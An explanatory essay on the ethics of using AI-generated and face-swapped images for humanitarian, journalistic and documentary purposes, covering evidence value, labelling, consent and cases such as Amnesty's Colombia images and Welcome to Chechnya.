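# Using AI-generated images for public benefit: justification, consent and labelling

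## What synthetic images are and why public-interest groups use them

A synthetic image is a picture, still or moving, that a generative AI model has produced in whole or in part. Charities, human rights groups, broadcasters, artists and medical researchers use such images for work they regard as serving the public, from protecting a witness to raising money for refugees. Many of the images are photorealistic, meaning that a viewer could mistake them for photographs. Most of the argument about their use concerns this likeness, because a photorealistic image of a refugee camp, unlike a watercolour of one, may mislead viewers about its origin.

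The terms for synthetic images are not settled. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), a set of recommendations for companies, publishers and creators, uses "synthetic media" for any visual, auditory or mixed content that someone has generated or modified, often with AI. "Deepfake" is a narrower term for a synthetic image, video or sound that would falsely appear authentic, and European Union law defines it more narrowly still.

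### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures. *Text to Image explained*, a guide from the photography museum Foam, puts the collection for a large system at millions and sometimes billions of images, and notes that labelling them takes a lot of human labour. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists three sources of data for the company's recent image models: publicly available internet material, material from partner organisations, and material supplied by users, trainers and researchers. The network learns from these examples to link words with visual patterns, such as the almond-shaped dark patches that often appear in pictures captioned "cat".

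The most common method, diffusion, generates images by removing noise. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the steps. During training, software adds random noise to a captioned picture. A neural network receives the noisy picture, a number indicating how much noise the software added, and the caption, which a separate program has converted into numbers. The network then predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and actual noise over a vast number of pictures, until it can estimate the noise in an image for almost any caption.

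To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and a prompt, the user's written request. The network estimates the noise, the system removes some of it, and the cycle repeats, with the prompt guiding every step. The system does not look up a stored photograph. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture, so a request for "a grieving mother in a refugee camp" could produce countless different women, and the camp shown is not a real place.

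A second family of models, called autoregressive models, builds the picture by predicting one small unit after another, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Semantic Context Matters* (2025) describes these models and puts their quality on a par with diffusion. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, they are strong at understanding context, but part of the computation grows with the square of the number of units. The difference between the two methods hardly matters to somebody judging a finished picture, because both compose the image from learned patterns.

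Many current tools also accept a picture as a starting point. The image generator described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) can transform an image the user uploads, so a synthetic image may contain much of a real photograph.

In face replacement, a crew films a real person, and software then swaps that person's face for another's while keeping the expressions and movements. The makers of the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) used it to protect people fleeing persecution. The philosopher Hyska, in *The politics of past and future*, distinguishes totally synthetic media from partially synthetic media, such as face swaps, which rest on existing footage. In a face-replaced interview, the camera records the room, the gestures and the pauses, and only the face is changed. There are also two real people to consider, the one the film hides and the one whose face appears.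 A wholly synthetic portrait has no underlying footage and usually no identifiable sitter.

### Why a photograph counts as a trace

People treat a photograph as evidence because what was in front of the lens shapes the picture. As Hausken (2024) describes in *Photorealism versus photography*, light from the subject passes through the lens to a sensor, the sensor converts the light into an electronic signal, and the camera turns the signal into an image file. *Photographs Are Not Transparent* gives the example of an ancestor's photograph, which would have looked different if she had been smiling rather than frowning.

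A careful drawing can depend on its subject too, but only through the person who draws it. In *The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Abell recounts the philosopher Kendall Walton's thought experiment about an explorer who comes back from the jungle with pictures of a dinosaur. If the pictures are sketches, we rely on the explorer's belief that there was a dinosaur. If they are photographs, they depict a dinosaur whatever the explorer believed. Walton also held that we literally see the dinosaur through the photograph. *Photographs Are Not Transparent* rejects that conclusion, and Abell thinks it doesn't adequately explain why photographs are good evidence. On Abell's account, they are good evidence because the process that makes them is reliable and because they are rich in detail, including detail that nobody noticed at the time, which is why detectives study photographs of a crime scene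 rather than paintings of one.

Abell notes that a botanical drawing can present the typical features of a species, whereas a photograph can depict only one particular plant. A synthetic image can also present typical features, which is a reason not to dismiss all synthetic images as fakery.

A wholly synthetic image does not depend on the scene it depicts. Magnus (2023) points out in *Generative AI and photographic transparency* that, like a photograph, a generated image can resemble a person or thing named in the prompt regardless of what the user believes about them. But the resemblance comes from the training pictures. A prompt for a flooded street in Lagos produces a flooded street whether or not it has rained there.

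Hyska distinguishes telling people something, which relies on their trust in the speaker, from showing them, which gives them independent evidence. Photographs made it possible to show distant and past events. Hyska argues that once an audience knows an image is synthetic, presenting it can at most tell them something, as a pen-and-paper drawing would. A charity that publishes an openly synthetic picture of an atrocity is therefore asking the public to take its word for what happened. The picture adds no evidence, though the charity may be trustworthy and may have testimony to support its account.

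Synthetic images become a problem when the audience does not know they are synthetic. Hausken stresses that photorealism is a style. Painters were imitating photographs by hand in the late 1960s, and film studios add artificial lens flares to computer-generated scenes because audiences associate flares with cameras. In Abell's example, a viewer who mistakes a photorealist painting for a photograph overestimates its value as evidence. Photorealistic synthetic images can cause the same error, and anyone who can type a prompt can make them. *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes* attributes much of the harm of deepfakes to the chance that people will mistake them for photographs, combined with the belief that photographs capture actual events.

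How often people make the mistake depends heavily on the test. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people sort real photographs from synthetic ones in a set chosen to be difficult. Their average accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the human participants recognised 84.7% of synthetic portraits and 85.7% of real ones, and did worse on images from ChatGPT-4o (80.4%) than on those from Google's Imagen 3 (88.9%). The higher figures probably overstate how well ordinary viewers would do. Participants knew that some of the pictures were synthetic and were looking for signs, unlike a person scrolling past an appeal, and the generators have improved since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates how much more realistic the output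 of leading tools became between 2022 and late 2025, and OpenAI acknowledges "heightened realism" in its Images 2.5 models over their predecessor.

Interviewed by Torgersen in *AI images are not fake photographs*, Hausken disputes the contrast between honest photographs and dishonest synthetic images. She argues that a photograph has always been a rhetorical device, and recalls how Norwegian press photographers in the 1990s crouched to photograph politicians of one party up the nostrils. She thinks an image should be judged by its function. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK hurriedly replaced a synthetic picture of power lines with a stock photograph in a short item on electricity prices, she found the change pointless because neither picture documented anything. That seems right for power lines, but the argument is less convincing for a beating or an air strike, where the audience wants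 to know whether the event happened and a camera recording can help to show that.

### What the images are for

The uses fall under five purposes:

- Film-makers and rights groups hide the identity of people whom recognition would put in danger.
- Artists and advocates picture what nobody filmed, such as the lives of detainees in Australia's camps on Manus and Nauru.
- Relatives and campaigners give the dead or the missing a face, and sometimes a voice, with which to address the living.
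- Charities and activists illustrate campaigns and fundraising appeals.
- Medical researchers generate artificial scans and other clinical images with which to train software.

Users give mostly practical reasons. Jumbert, in *Trust, authenticity and the representation of suffering*, a study of humanitarian communication, finds that aid organisations are generally reluctant to use synthetic images but make exceptions where security restrictions keep photographers out, or where publishing a real photograph would be problematic and a synthetic one protects "the real refugees". Privacy is a related reason. Humanitarian organisations have become much warier of showing injured people and children over the past few decades, and medical researchers have to protect patients' confidentiality. Hann, in *The ethics of using AI imagery*, adds speed and cost, and observes that small organisations in the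 Global South may lack the budget to commission photographs.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. An organisation cannot pay to get a photographer into a closed detention camp, but one that is short of time or money can often find an existing photograph or publish a drawing. Hann also quotes the bioethicist Arsenii Alenichev, who admires projects in which artists and refugees reconstruct experiences together but warns that they are slow and expensive. He doubts that fair representation is possible when the goal is to save money. Hann's own organisation, the Dutch peacebuilding group Mensen met een Missie, has so far declined to use synthetic images and works with photographers from the countries concerned. Most of the humanitarian organisations Jumbert consulted over eighteen months said they intended never to use synthetic images, because their credibility depends on authentic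 pictures.

People who create synthetic images can choose whether to make them look like photographs. "All Eyes on Rafah", a synthetic image about the war in Gaza, spread across social media in 2024. Jumbert notes that the image left little doubt that it was artificial, and it reportedly became the most-shared image on the internet.

### What critics fear

The first worry is deception. Viewers may mistake a synthetic image for a record of a real event, and as convincing fakes become more common, wrongdoers can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) describe a photograph of rows of small graves, dug after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Some opposition accounts immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic. They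 also describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Strangers accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered lettering on his blanket was garbled, as it often is on cheap textiles.

Synthetic images can feed such denial directly. After floods hit thousands of tents in Gaza in November 2026, social media users shared a picture of a film crew surrounding a flooded tent as proof that the media were staging the suffering. Driver reported in *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship* that the picture was synthetic. None of this came from charities, but Jumbert argues that they should still care, because every aid organisation relies on the public's trust in crisis images, and misuse by one may harm the others.

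Partnership on AI asks creators to be open about how they obtained informed consent from the people in manipulated content, with an exception for reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive work. This suits face replacement, but a wholly synthetic image may have no subject to ask, and an organisation might conclude that its consent rules no longer apply. Hann argues against this conclusion because such a picture still shapes what audiences believe about who suffers and who helps, and the community it is supposed to represent has had no say in it. Consent is also an issue for the people in the training pictures. OpenAI says that it filters its data to reduce personal information, which is a weaker promise than removing it.

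The remaining worry, stereotyped depiction, follows fairly directly from how the models work. A model trained on captioned images will tend to produce the kind of picture that usually accompanies the word "poverty", and decades of charity advertising have done much to shape that picture. Critics call imagery that displays suffering in stereotyped ways to win attention or donations "poverty porn", and in 2025 researchers accused aid agencies of producing a synthetic version of it. Hann concedes that images of hardship can bring in more money from some donors, so an organisation that stops using them may raise less.

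### Labels and marks

Disclosure is the usual answer to the fear of deception, and it takes two forms. A visible label is a notice the audience can see or hear that an image is synthetic. A machine-readable mark is information in or attached to a file that lets software identify the image as synthetic. Partnership on AI calls visible labels direct disclosure and machine-readable marks indirect disclosure.

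OpenAI's Images 2.5 models add two machine-readable marks to each image. One is a provenance record, which is signed data attached to the file about how someone made and edited it, in an industry format called C2PA. The other is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that is embedded in the image itself and can be found with a detector. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) explains that in October 2026 the same type of watermark helped fact-checkers identify a widely shared picture of protesters with fireworks and Palestinian flags in Paris.

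## Deciding whether a synthetic image is justified

A label shows where an image came from, but the earlier decision to make the image should depend on what viewers are likely to conclude from it. Suppose a rights group publishes a photorealistic synthetic image of soldiers burning a village. Viewers could be mistaken about appearance, believing that the attack, the houses and the uniforms looked as shown. They could also be mistaken about witnessing, believing that the group had somebody there with a camera, or about typicality, believing that soldiers in this war usually burn whole villages when in most recorded attacks they burned one or two houses.

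The label "AI-generated illustration" can correct the mistakes about appearance and witnessing, as long as viewers notice it and it stays with the image when others repost it. It does not correct the mistake about typicality, because it describes the picture's origin and not how common such scenes are. A real photograph can mislead in the same way, as when a charity visits a clinic full of recovering children and publishes a photograph of the one who is starving. But a photographer can only choose among scenes that happened, whereas an image generator will produce any scene and tends towards the stereotype. Publishers can correct the mistake by showing how they chose the scene. For example, a caption could give the number of witnesses who described burnings, or the picture could be based on one well-documented attack rather than on a general prompt.

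A label may do less than publishers hope, even to correct impressions of how something looked. Whiteman, in *These images aren't real*, quotes the psychologist Kim Wade as saying that doctored photographs of a public event change people's impressions of it even when they carry a warning.

### A test from WITNESS's guidance

WITNESS is a human rights organisation that helps people use video and technology to defend their rights. In guidance that it published in June 2023, anlen and Vazquez Llorente (2023) explain where they think generative AI can help advocacy and where it should stay out. They group their questions by type of use rather than in a sequence. For a picture of an event, though, the questions can run in an order that settles the easiest cases first:

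1. *Does real footage exist, and can the organisation obtain it?* If so, the organisation should not generate the people or the event. Photojournalists and local documentation teams risk their safety to record abuses, and audiences in these situations expect real information about real events.
2. *How much accuracy will viewers expect from this genre?* A fiction film about human rights has room for invention. A factual report exposing abuses carries an implicit promise of accuracy and realism. The organisation therefore needs verified information to work from, a person to check the facts and tone of the result, and a way to tell viewers about the gaps between what it knows and what the picture shows.
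3. *Would the image weaken other people's evidence?* Large international groups help to set standards. If they make synthetic images look normal, the cost may fall on small local groups, whose governments are already trying to discredit their footage.

The authors distinguish between generating a whole event and altering a face, figure or voice in real footage, so the rule about existing footage doesn't forbid face replacement. They also note that expectations can change when somebody uses a picture for another purpose. An illustration made for an exhibition may look like a news photograph once it is on somebody's phone.

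They expected to revise their advice as the technology developed, but no later version appears to have replaced the 2023 guidance, and WITNESS (2025) still linked to it in an October 2025 submission to the UN human rights office. The guidance's age matters most for the question about genre. In 2023 the authors could treat deformed bodies as a common fault of AI tools. Viewers could also recognise a picture as synthetic by such faults, but publishers can no longer count on that.

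The guidance also doesn't account for footage that is easy to obtain but dangerous to publish, because its rule depends only on whether footage exists and is obtainable. Amnesty International defended its best-known use of synthetic images by arguing that real footage would be dangerous to publish.

### Amnesty International's Colombia images

In 2021, a national strike in Colombia over an unpopular tax rise grew into mass protests. At least 40 people died. Baker's *Amnesty International removes AI generated images after criticism* reports that Amnesty's Norwegian account posted three synthetic images on Twitter to mark the second anniversary. They also appeared on an Instagram account with more than a million followers. Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images* describes the label as a small notice in the bottom-left corner reading "Illustrations produced by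 artificial intelligence".

One image showed police officers dragging a woman away. The Guardian's *Amnesty International criticised for using AI-generated images* (2023) pointed out that the faces looked smoothed and warped, the stripes of the protester's flag were in the wrong order, and the police uniform was out of date.

Amnesty used synthetic images to protect protesters, many of whom had covered their faces for fear of the security forces. The authorities were still prosecuting some of those who had not. USA Art News' *Amnesty International Faces Backlash From Photographers for Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Protestors* reports that Amnesty consulted partner organisations in Colombia and concluded that showing real faces would expose people to reprisals. Amnesty also said it had never intended to make images that people could mistake for real life, and had left imperfections in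 on purpose. In a statement in Australian Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash*, a spokesperson added that the vivid colours and artistic style served to distinguish the images from photographs and to honour the victims.

Photojournalists were not persuaded. Pontone observed in *Amnesty International Slammed Over AI Protest Images* that there were plenty of real photographs of the protests, and human rights campaigners feared that the images could discredit the people who document abuses. Amnesty deleted the images, and its director for the Americas, Erika Guevara Rosas, said it did not want the criticism to distract from its message in support of the victims.

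The images fail on the question about existing footage. Amnesty's safety argument is a serious reason not to show identifiable faces, but it doesn't justify generating a scene. Amnesty could have blurred the faces in real photographs or looked for pictures of the many protesters who, by its own account, had covered their faces. Both options carry some risk, since clothing can identify a person and, as anlen and Vazquez Llorente warn, somebody may be able to reverse a disguise. But an organisation that rejects such options ought to explain why.

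The images do little better on genre, because Amnesty was using them to promote its reports on police abuses, and people expect such reports to be accurate. The deliberate imperfections were a poor signal, since people who know Colombia would probably see the wrong flag as carelessness and others would miss it. The harm to other people's evidence is harder to judge. The risk the campaigners described is plausible, and a government accused of abuses has good reason to exploit such images, but this is a prediction about how officials would behave.

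The label addressed appearance and witnessing for viewers who saw it, but not typicality. CoinMarketCap, a cryptocurrency site that covered the affair, quotes the media scholar Roland Meyer's complaint that image synthesis "reproduces and reinforces visual stereotypes almost by default". A notice in the corner of an image could not have answered that complaint. Amnesty withdrew the images without conceding that they had deceived anybody. The clearest damage was that people spent the anniversary arguing about Amnesty's pictures rather than about the Colombian police.

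### Real images only, or abuses that nobody sees

Amnesty could have avoided the argument with a flat rule like the one at Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. In *Real stories deserve real images*, Barollier (2026), Gavi's head of communications and a former news photographer, writes that Gavi will never use AI-generated imagery to depict real people, communities or settings, and calls this a matter of principle. Barollier argues that Gavi owes the truth to its audiences and to the people it features, and that a generated picture of a community may caricature it even when the maker means well.

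The rule has practical merits too. Gavi's story platform depends on nearly 100 professional freelancers from the countries where it works, and they know the settings they are recording. A photograph of a vaccination session is also some evidence that the session took place. Esther Pordon, who handles communications for Mensen met een Missie, told her colleague Hann that if an organisation fabricated its scenes, donors could start to doubt the work itself. A flat rule is also easier to keep than a test, because when budgets are shrinking and a generator costs $10 a month, a communications team can usually find some reason to treat its own case as an exception.

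Barollier also argues that audiences are turning against "AI slop" and that platforms are starting to demote it. This is weaker support for a principle, because tastes and algorithms change, and most slop is mass-produced and has little in common with one carefully labelled picture.

Gavi can follow its rule partly because photographers can generally attend a vaccination session, whereas they can't walk into a secret prison. The best argument against such a rule is that those who commit abuses often control who may bring a camera, so an organisation that publishes only real images lets the abuser decide which abuses the public will see. Whiteman reports, for example, that journalists had limited access to Australia's offshore detention camps and that detainees could not at first have mobile phones. Outsiders got their first proper look at life on Manus Island in 2017, in a film that a detained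 refugee shot on a hidden phone, and few visual records exist of the alleged violence. This scarcity was part of the reason for *Exhibit A-i*, a project that turned refugees' statements into synthetic images.

Written testimony remains available, but Wade told Whiteman that people generally find events more believable and memorable when they see them in images than when they only read about them. Advocates will take this as a reason to make the image, but it is also the main reason for caution, because the image makes the testimony more believable without adding evidence. If the testimony is true, a picture may bring it the attention it deserves. If the witness has misremembered something, or the designer has filled a gap with a guess, the picture will make the error more convincing. The argument from unseen abuses therefore depends on how well the testimony has been checked.

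It also doesn't establish that the picture has to look like a photograph.

### Drawings and openly stylised images

Gavi itself uses generative AI for abstract illustrations, non-realistic animation and conceptual graphics. It objects to synthetic depictions of reality rather than to the software, so a third option is to use a drawing or a synthetic image that nobody would mistake for a photograph.

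The main advantage of a non-photorealistic style is that it acts as a label that survives reposting. Cropping out a notice takes much less effort than making a charcoal drawing look like news footage. The spread of "All Eyes on Rafah" also showed that an image doesn't always need to be photorealistic to reach a large audience. Documentary makers have a long tradition of using animation, as anlen and Vazquez Llorente point out. The two writers accept AI visuals for testimony that has no footage, provided the publisher presents them as artistic expression and not as a literal record.

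Drawings can still mislead about appearance. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Rini (2020) recalls seeing a painting of the temple at Agrigento in Sicily, which she had visited, and feeling that something was wrong. A photograph confirmed that the painter had rearranged the temple and the city for the sake of the composition, producing an impossible view. But people already treat paintings with some caution, as they treat a person's word. They are less likely to be as cautious with a picture that looks like a photograph.

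If realistic images make a claim feel truer, a drawing may persuade fewer people, though some of that lost persuasion was never legitimate. Commissioning an artist also adds another person's interpretation to the witness's account, whereas the lawyers behind *Exhibit A-i* chose AI partly to give the refugees more control over the result. A stylised image can still be as clichéd as a photorealistic one, for example if it shows a weeping mother among tents.

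Photorealism needs a justification beyond the one for making a picture at all. Face replacement has one, since a film-maker wants to keep a real person's expressions. It is much harder to see why an illustration of an event could not be a drawing. Amnesty's Colombia images fell somewhere between a drawing and a photorealistic image. Amnesty thought of them as plainly artistic, while Pontone described the scenes as photorealistic.

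### Whether fakes weaken real photographs

WITNESS's concern for other people's evidence presupposes that synthetic images can damage trust in real ones, and Rini gives the fullest argument that they can. Most of what people know about public events comes from the testimony of others, and recordings make that testimony more reliable in two ways. People can use them to correct false statements, as when a tape from June 1972 exposed President Nixon's part in the Watergate cover-up. Recordings also discourage false statements, because anyone who speaks about a public event knows that somebody may have recorded it. Rini considers this second effect more important and calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for testimony.

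Her greatest worry is that people will come to distrust every recording, not that they will believe fakes. With each public dispute over whether a tape is real, the audience would learn that tapes can be challenged. Eventually, people would trust a recording no more than a painting, which is only as reliable as its maker's reputation, and speakers would have less reason to be careful.

Rini argues that losing confidence in moving images would be more disturbing than losing confidence in photographs, because moving images feel more like reality. This is part of her answer to the objection that people still trust photographs after decades of Photoshop. She also points out that anyone who doubts a recording can currently ask for a second one of the same event, though AI can generate that one too.

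The philosopher Fallis raises a similar worry in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). On the account of information he uses, fakes reduce how much information a video carries. As an invented example, suppose that a video of a beating surfaces in 50% of cases where a beating took place and in 1% of cases where none did. A viewer who had thought a beating as likely as not should now put the chance at about 98%. If fakes raise the 1% to 25%, the viewer should put it at only about 67%. This loss occurs even if nobody believes a fake. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis says that where fakes are cheap and easy to make, videos and photographs would be "no more probative, than a drawing".

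Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks that such predictions misdescribe why people trust photographs. Digital photographs have been easy to manipulate for years without a catastrophe. Following the philosopher Dominic Lopes, he explains this by the norms of the trades that use photographs as evidence. In a newsroom or a forensic laboratory, manipulation is unprofessional and is punished. Viewers rely on a whole practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, much as they rely on the people who design and maintain a thermometer. On this view, the reliability of photographs depends on whether the people who produce them keep to their norms, and better forging tools do not by themselves determine that. Habgood-Coote still sees grounds for concern, because social practices can decay.

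This account seems more useful to an organisation deciding whether to use a synthetic image. An openly labelled drawing breaks no norm of documentary photography. In Fallis's terms, it isn't a false signal either, because nobody counts it as a video of the event. A photorealistic scene with a faint label, posted where the organisation usually posts photographs, is more damaging. It becomes a false signal as soon as somebody crops out the label, and it weakens a convention that other people's evidence depends on.

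Philosophers who defend beneficial uses accept much of this danger. They point out that people both seek knowledge and are known about by others, and that synthetic media can help them in both roles. A museum in Florida used deepfake technology to let visitors meet a life-size Salvador Dalí speaking his own words, and a health charity had David Beckham deliver a message about malaria in nine languages. A survivor of abuse can speak from behind a virtual mask that conveys emotion but hides their identity. Satirists can mock the powerful, and small film-makers can use effects that only studios could once afford. People also settled disputes for centuries before photography without any recordings to check, which offers some reassurance, though they did not live in large modern democracies.

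None of these benefits depends on deceiving anyone, which separates them from the fakes that worry Rini and Fallis. That doesn't mean they outweigh the harm others do with the same technology. But an organisation only has to consider how much harm or benefit its own image would add, because refusing to use the technology would not remove it from the world.

### What experiments show about the liar's dividend

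In 2018 Cameroon's communication minister dismissed a video as fake, though Amnesty International believed it showed Cameroonian soldiers executing civilians. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report the largest test of whether such denials work, five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some read about it, and in two of the experiments others watched the video. In four of the experiments the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then rated their support for the politician.

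Lying in response to written reports raised support for the politician. Pooled across the four experiments, the increase was 0.17 standard deviations when the lie appealed to uncertainty and 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim.

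The lie mostly failed against video. The only clear gain in four comparisons was 0.14 standard deviations, when politicians blamed their opponents in the November 2022 experiment. Schiff and colleagues can't say why that result differed from the earlier one. More people had heard of deepfakes by then, but the survey also came right after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger.

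Two other results complicate the gloomier predictions. The false claims did not reduce people's general trust in the media, but that trust was already low, and a single exposure is a weak test of the slow erosion Rini describes. Claiming that a story was misinformation also worked at least as well as simply denying it, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the talk of fakes and how much from the denial itself.

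The experiments provide only indirect evidence about labelled, well-meant images. No participant saw a charity's synthetic picture before judging a denial, so the experiments did not test whether such pictures make denials more believable. The participants were judging embarrassing remarks by American politicians, not killings by a foreign army, and the last experiment took place before today's image generators existed.

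The gap between text and video still matters when choosing an image. An organisation that has only testimony is in the position where denial worked best, and a synthetic illustration doesn't change that, because it records nothing. Real footage might, which is another reason to search thoroughly for it before generating a substitute.

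## Hiding the identity of a person at risk

Sometimes publishing good footage would endanger the person speaking in it. Face replacement is one way to publish it without exposing the speaker, and the best-documented example is *Welcome to Chechnya*, David France's film about activists who help gay and lesbian people escape from the Russian republic of Chechnya. Thomson's *Digital Disguise* reports that since 2017 the government there has imprisoned and tortured gay people and pressed families to kill their own relatives. A young woman called Anya in the film was sure that her father, a government official, would kill her if he found out about her.

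France promised the people he filmed a disguise so good that their own mothers wouldn't recognise them, though he had no idea at the time how to make one.

### The procedure in *Welcome to Chechnya*

France got his subjects' consent before filming. He told the magazine VFX Voice that his first challenge was to raise the idea of filming with people who needed to stay anonymous, and that they worked out together how to protect and move the files. In befores & afters' *How 'Welcome to Chechnya' used A.I. and machine learning techniques* (2021), he adds that they agreed on condition that they could approve the method of disguise. That condition protected them more than a release form signed on the day of filming would have, because the disguise didn't exist yet and they couldn't have judged it then.

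The original footage is the most dangerous material such a production has, so it has to be protected from the first day. According to Kaufman, the crew of *Welcome to Chechnya* moved each recording from the camera card to an encrypted drive and then overwrote the card. They edited on computers that had never been connected to the internet and delivered the footage to the visual effects team by hand.

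France tried several other disguises first. Artists turned people into cartoon-like figures, but this exaggerated their noses, foreheads and ears and made some people easier to recognise. Dark glasses and masks either failed to hide people or looked too frivolous for the subject. He then found Ryan Laney and Johnny Han, two visual effects specialists who thought they could give each person somebody else's face.

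Thomson counts 22 people who needed protection and 22 volunteers who lent their faces, while Kaufman counts 23 volunteers. The volunteers were LGBTQ activists from New York and California. France looked for candidates on Instagram and sent pictures to Laney, who judged which face would suit which person. Over six days in an offline studio in Brooklyn, nine cameras filmed each volunteer. The crew recreated the lighting of the original scenes, so Anya's double sat in the fluorescent light of a burger restaurant, then in daylight, then in the dim light of an aircraft cabin. The volunteers only blinked, moved their eyes and spoke a sentence that contained the sounds of Russian, which gave the software every mouth shape it needed.

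The Batch, a newsletter on AI, reports that Laney combined conventional visual effects with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short numerical summary and rebuilds the picture from it. In the usual design for face replacement, one network compresses pictures of both the interviewee and the volunteer, so it learns features their faces share, such as pose and expression. A separate network for each person rebuilds that person's face. To change a face, the software compresses a frame of the interviewee and rebuilds it with the volunteer's network, which produces the volunteer's face with the interviewee's expression.

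An artist then has to blend the new face into the frame. Laney's team did this for more than 400 shots and over an hour of screen time, and checked every frame for position, colour and lighting. Laney allowed only technical corrections, so that nobody could improve a performance. Midway through the work, the new faces kept slipping off, and one appeared on a plant. These errors were dangerous because a single bad frame could expose somebody. Shots in which people turned away from the camera took the most work, because the software lost the points it used to track their faces.

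Electronically altered voices sounded like machines, so Russian-speaking volunteers re-recorded the dialogue. The team also removed identifying clothing and jewellery, as well as kitchen and bathroom products in safe houses outside Russia, because the products might have shown which country a house was in.

None of this disguises the story. Anya's uncle had threatened to expose her unless she had sex with him, and he could recognise that account without seeing her face. The subject should review the film's words as well as its pictures, because only the subject knows who else has heard the story. A review can also help the subject. One man told the team that watching his disguised self had helped him process what had happened, because it was like watching someone else go through it.

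The film opens with the notice "For their safety, people fleeing for their lives have been digitally disguised." Laney could have made the new faces undetectable, but he and France left a soft halo around them and exaggerated it in the first 20 or so shots. An editor cut some dialogue from those opening minutes so that viewers would look at the faces instead of reading subtitles. The Russian activists mostly appear undisguised, so viewers can also tell from the halo who is in danger. Unlike the opening notice, the halo stays in the picture when somebody posts a clip. When a man known as Grisha speaks at a press conference under his real name, Maxim, the disguise dissolves and his own face appears.

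Before choosing this version, France had the psychologist Thalia Wheatley of Dartmouth College test the options on students (109 in Thomson's account, about 200 in France's recollection). The students disliked a version in which the subjects' own eyes showed through, and clearly preferred the one with the volunteers' eyes. Laney says they also found a disguised person slightly less unsettling than an undisguised one, because they worried about anyone whose face was exposed. The test showed that the disguise didn't repel viewers, but that doesn't establish whether they believed a disguised witness as readily as an undisguised one.

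### The BBC and CBC News

The BBC had a less dangerous version of the same problem in 2022, when it commissioned *I'm an Alcoholic: Inside Recovery*, a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members by tradition don't disclose their identity outside meetings. In Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees*, the BBC explains that it obtained every interviewee's consent to face replacement before shooting began. At the start of the programme, the narrator told viewers that a computer program had changed the interviewees' faces using deepfake technology, and explained why. The caption "Faces have been digitally altered" appeared whenever interviewees were on screen.

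Heavy blurring would also have hidden the three people interviewed, so safety alone didn't require this. Pamela Gordon, the executive producer, told the trade magazine Broadcast that blurring has connotations of wrongdoing, and these people had done nothing wrong. The BBC also thought that blurring so many interviewees would greatly weaken the film.

CBC News, Canada's public broadcaster, considered the technology for a local report on online romance fraud. One victim, a teacher in his early fifties, had lost tens of thousands of dollars and had told neither his family nor his friends. (CBC altered some details of the case for privacy.) Producers found software that would turn the footage of him into a virtual man of similar age, with a different voice but the same tone and emotions. CBC's standards office refused. Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* gives its reasons:

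- The software company was not open about how it used private data, so somebody might obtain the original video from it. CBC thought this unlikely for a fraud victim but a real concern in more controversial or legal stories.
- CBC did not understand the technology well enough to predict its results. The invented face might happen to look like a real person, or some combination of its features might point back to the source.
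- A face and a voice give the audience a subconscious impression of somebody's personality. CBC could not control that impression, and it might be wrong even if viewers knew that the character was synthetic.

CBC also doubted that enough viewers understood synthetic images for a label to prevent confusion. Its editor-in-chief later announced that CBC would not use AI to generate a voice or likeness for a confidential source, and would keep to familiar methods such as blurring and silhouette. World Press Freedom Canada's *Media Leaders Convene Canadian AI Journalism Alliance* (2025) notes that CBC published AI guidelines in November 2025, so anyone relying on the earlier rule should check it against them.

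CBC's first two reasons apply more to the product it was offered than to face replacement in general. A production can keep the footage on its own computers, as France did, and the BBC has since done the work in-house for another programme. A production can also use a volunteer's face, so that any resemblance is to someone who has agreed to it.

A volunteer takes on some of the danger. *Disguise without Disruption* (2023), a technical paper, argues that anonymisation should not rely on real identities at all, because doing so compromises both the person being hidden and the person whose face is used. France called his volunteers "human shields". Most of them had already campaigned about Chechnya and presumably knew what they were risking, but somebody with family in Grozny would be taking a much greater risk. Still, it seems better to expose a volunteer who understands the risk than a stranger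 who happens to look like an invented face and never consented.

The third reason is harder to answer, and the BBC raised a similar doubt about its own film. It asked whether an attractive replacement face might change how viewers feel about a person, and whether it is acceptable for a producer to change somebody's race. Blurring isn't neutral either, if it makes a victim look like a suspect. But a blur only withholds information, while a new face adds false information. An actor's face does this too, and CBC's standards allow re-enactments if the audience can clearly identify them. CBC's objection therefore depends largely on whether viewers understand what they are looking at. The BBC had not assessed what its audience thought of the technique or whether viewers understood the notices, and CBC said it had no data on how likely they were to be misled.

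### Blurring, silhouettes and actors

Having an actor read a transcript is one of the safest ways to protect a source on screen, because viewers never see the source's face or body or hear their voice. A silhouette hides the face but shows the outline of the head and the posture. How well blurring works depends on how thoroughly the editor does it. The BBC's guidelines require producers to obscure both face and hair, and recommend blurring over pixelation because pixelation is reversible. Face replacement usually leaves the hair unchanged.

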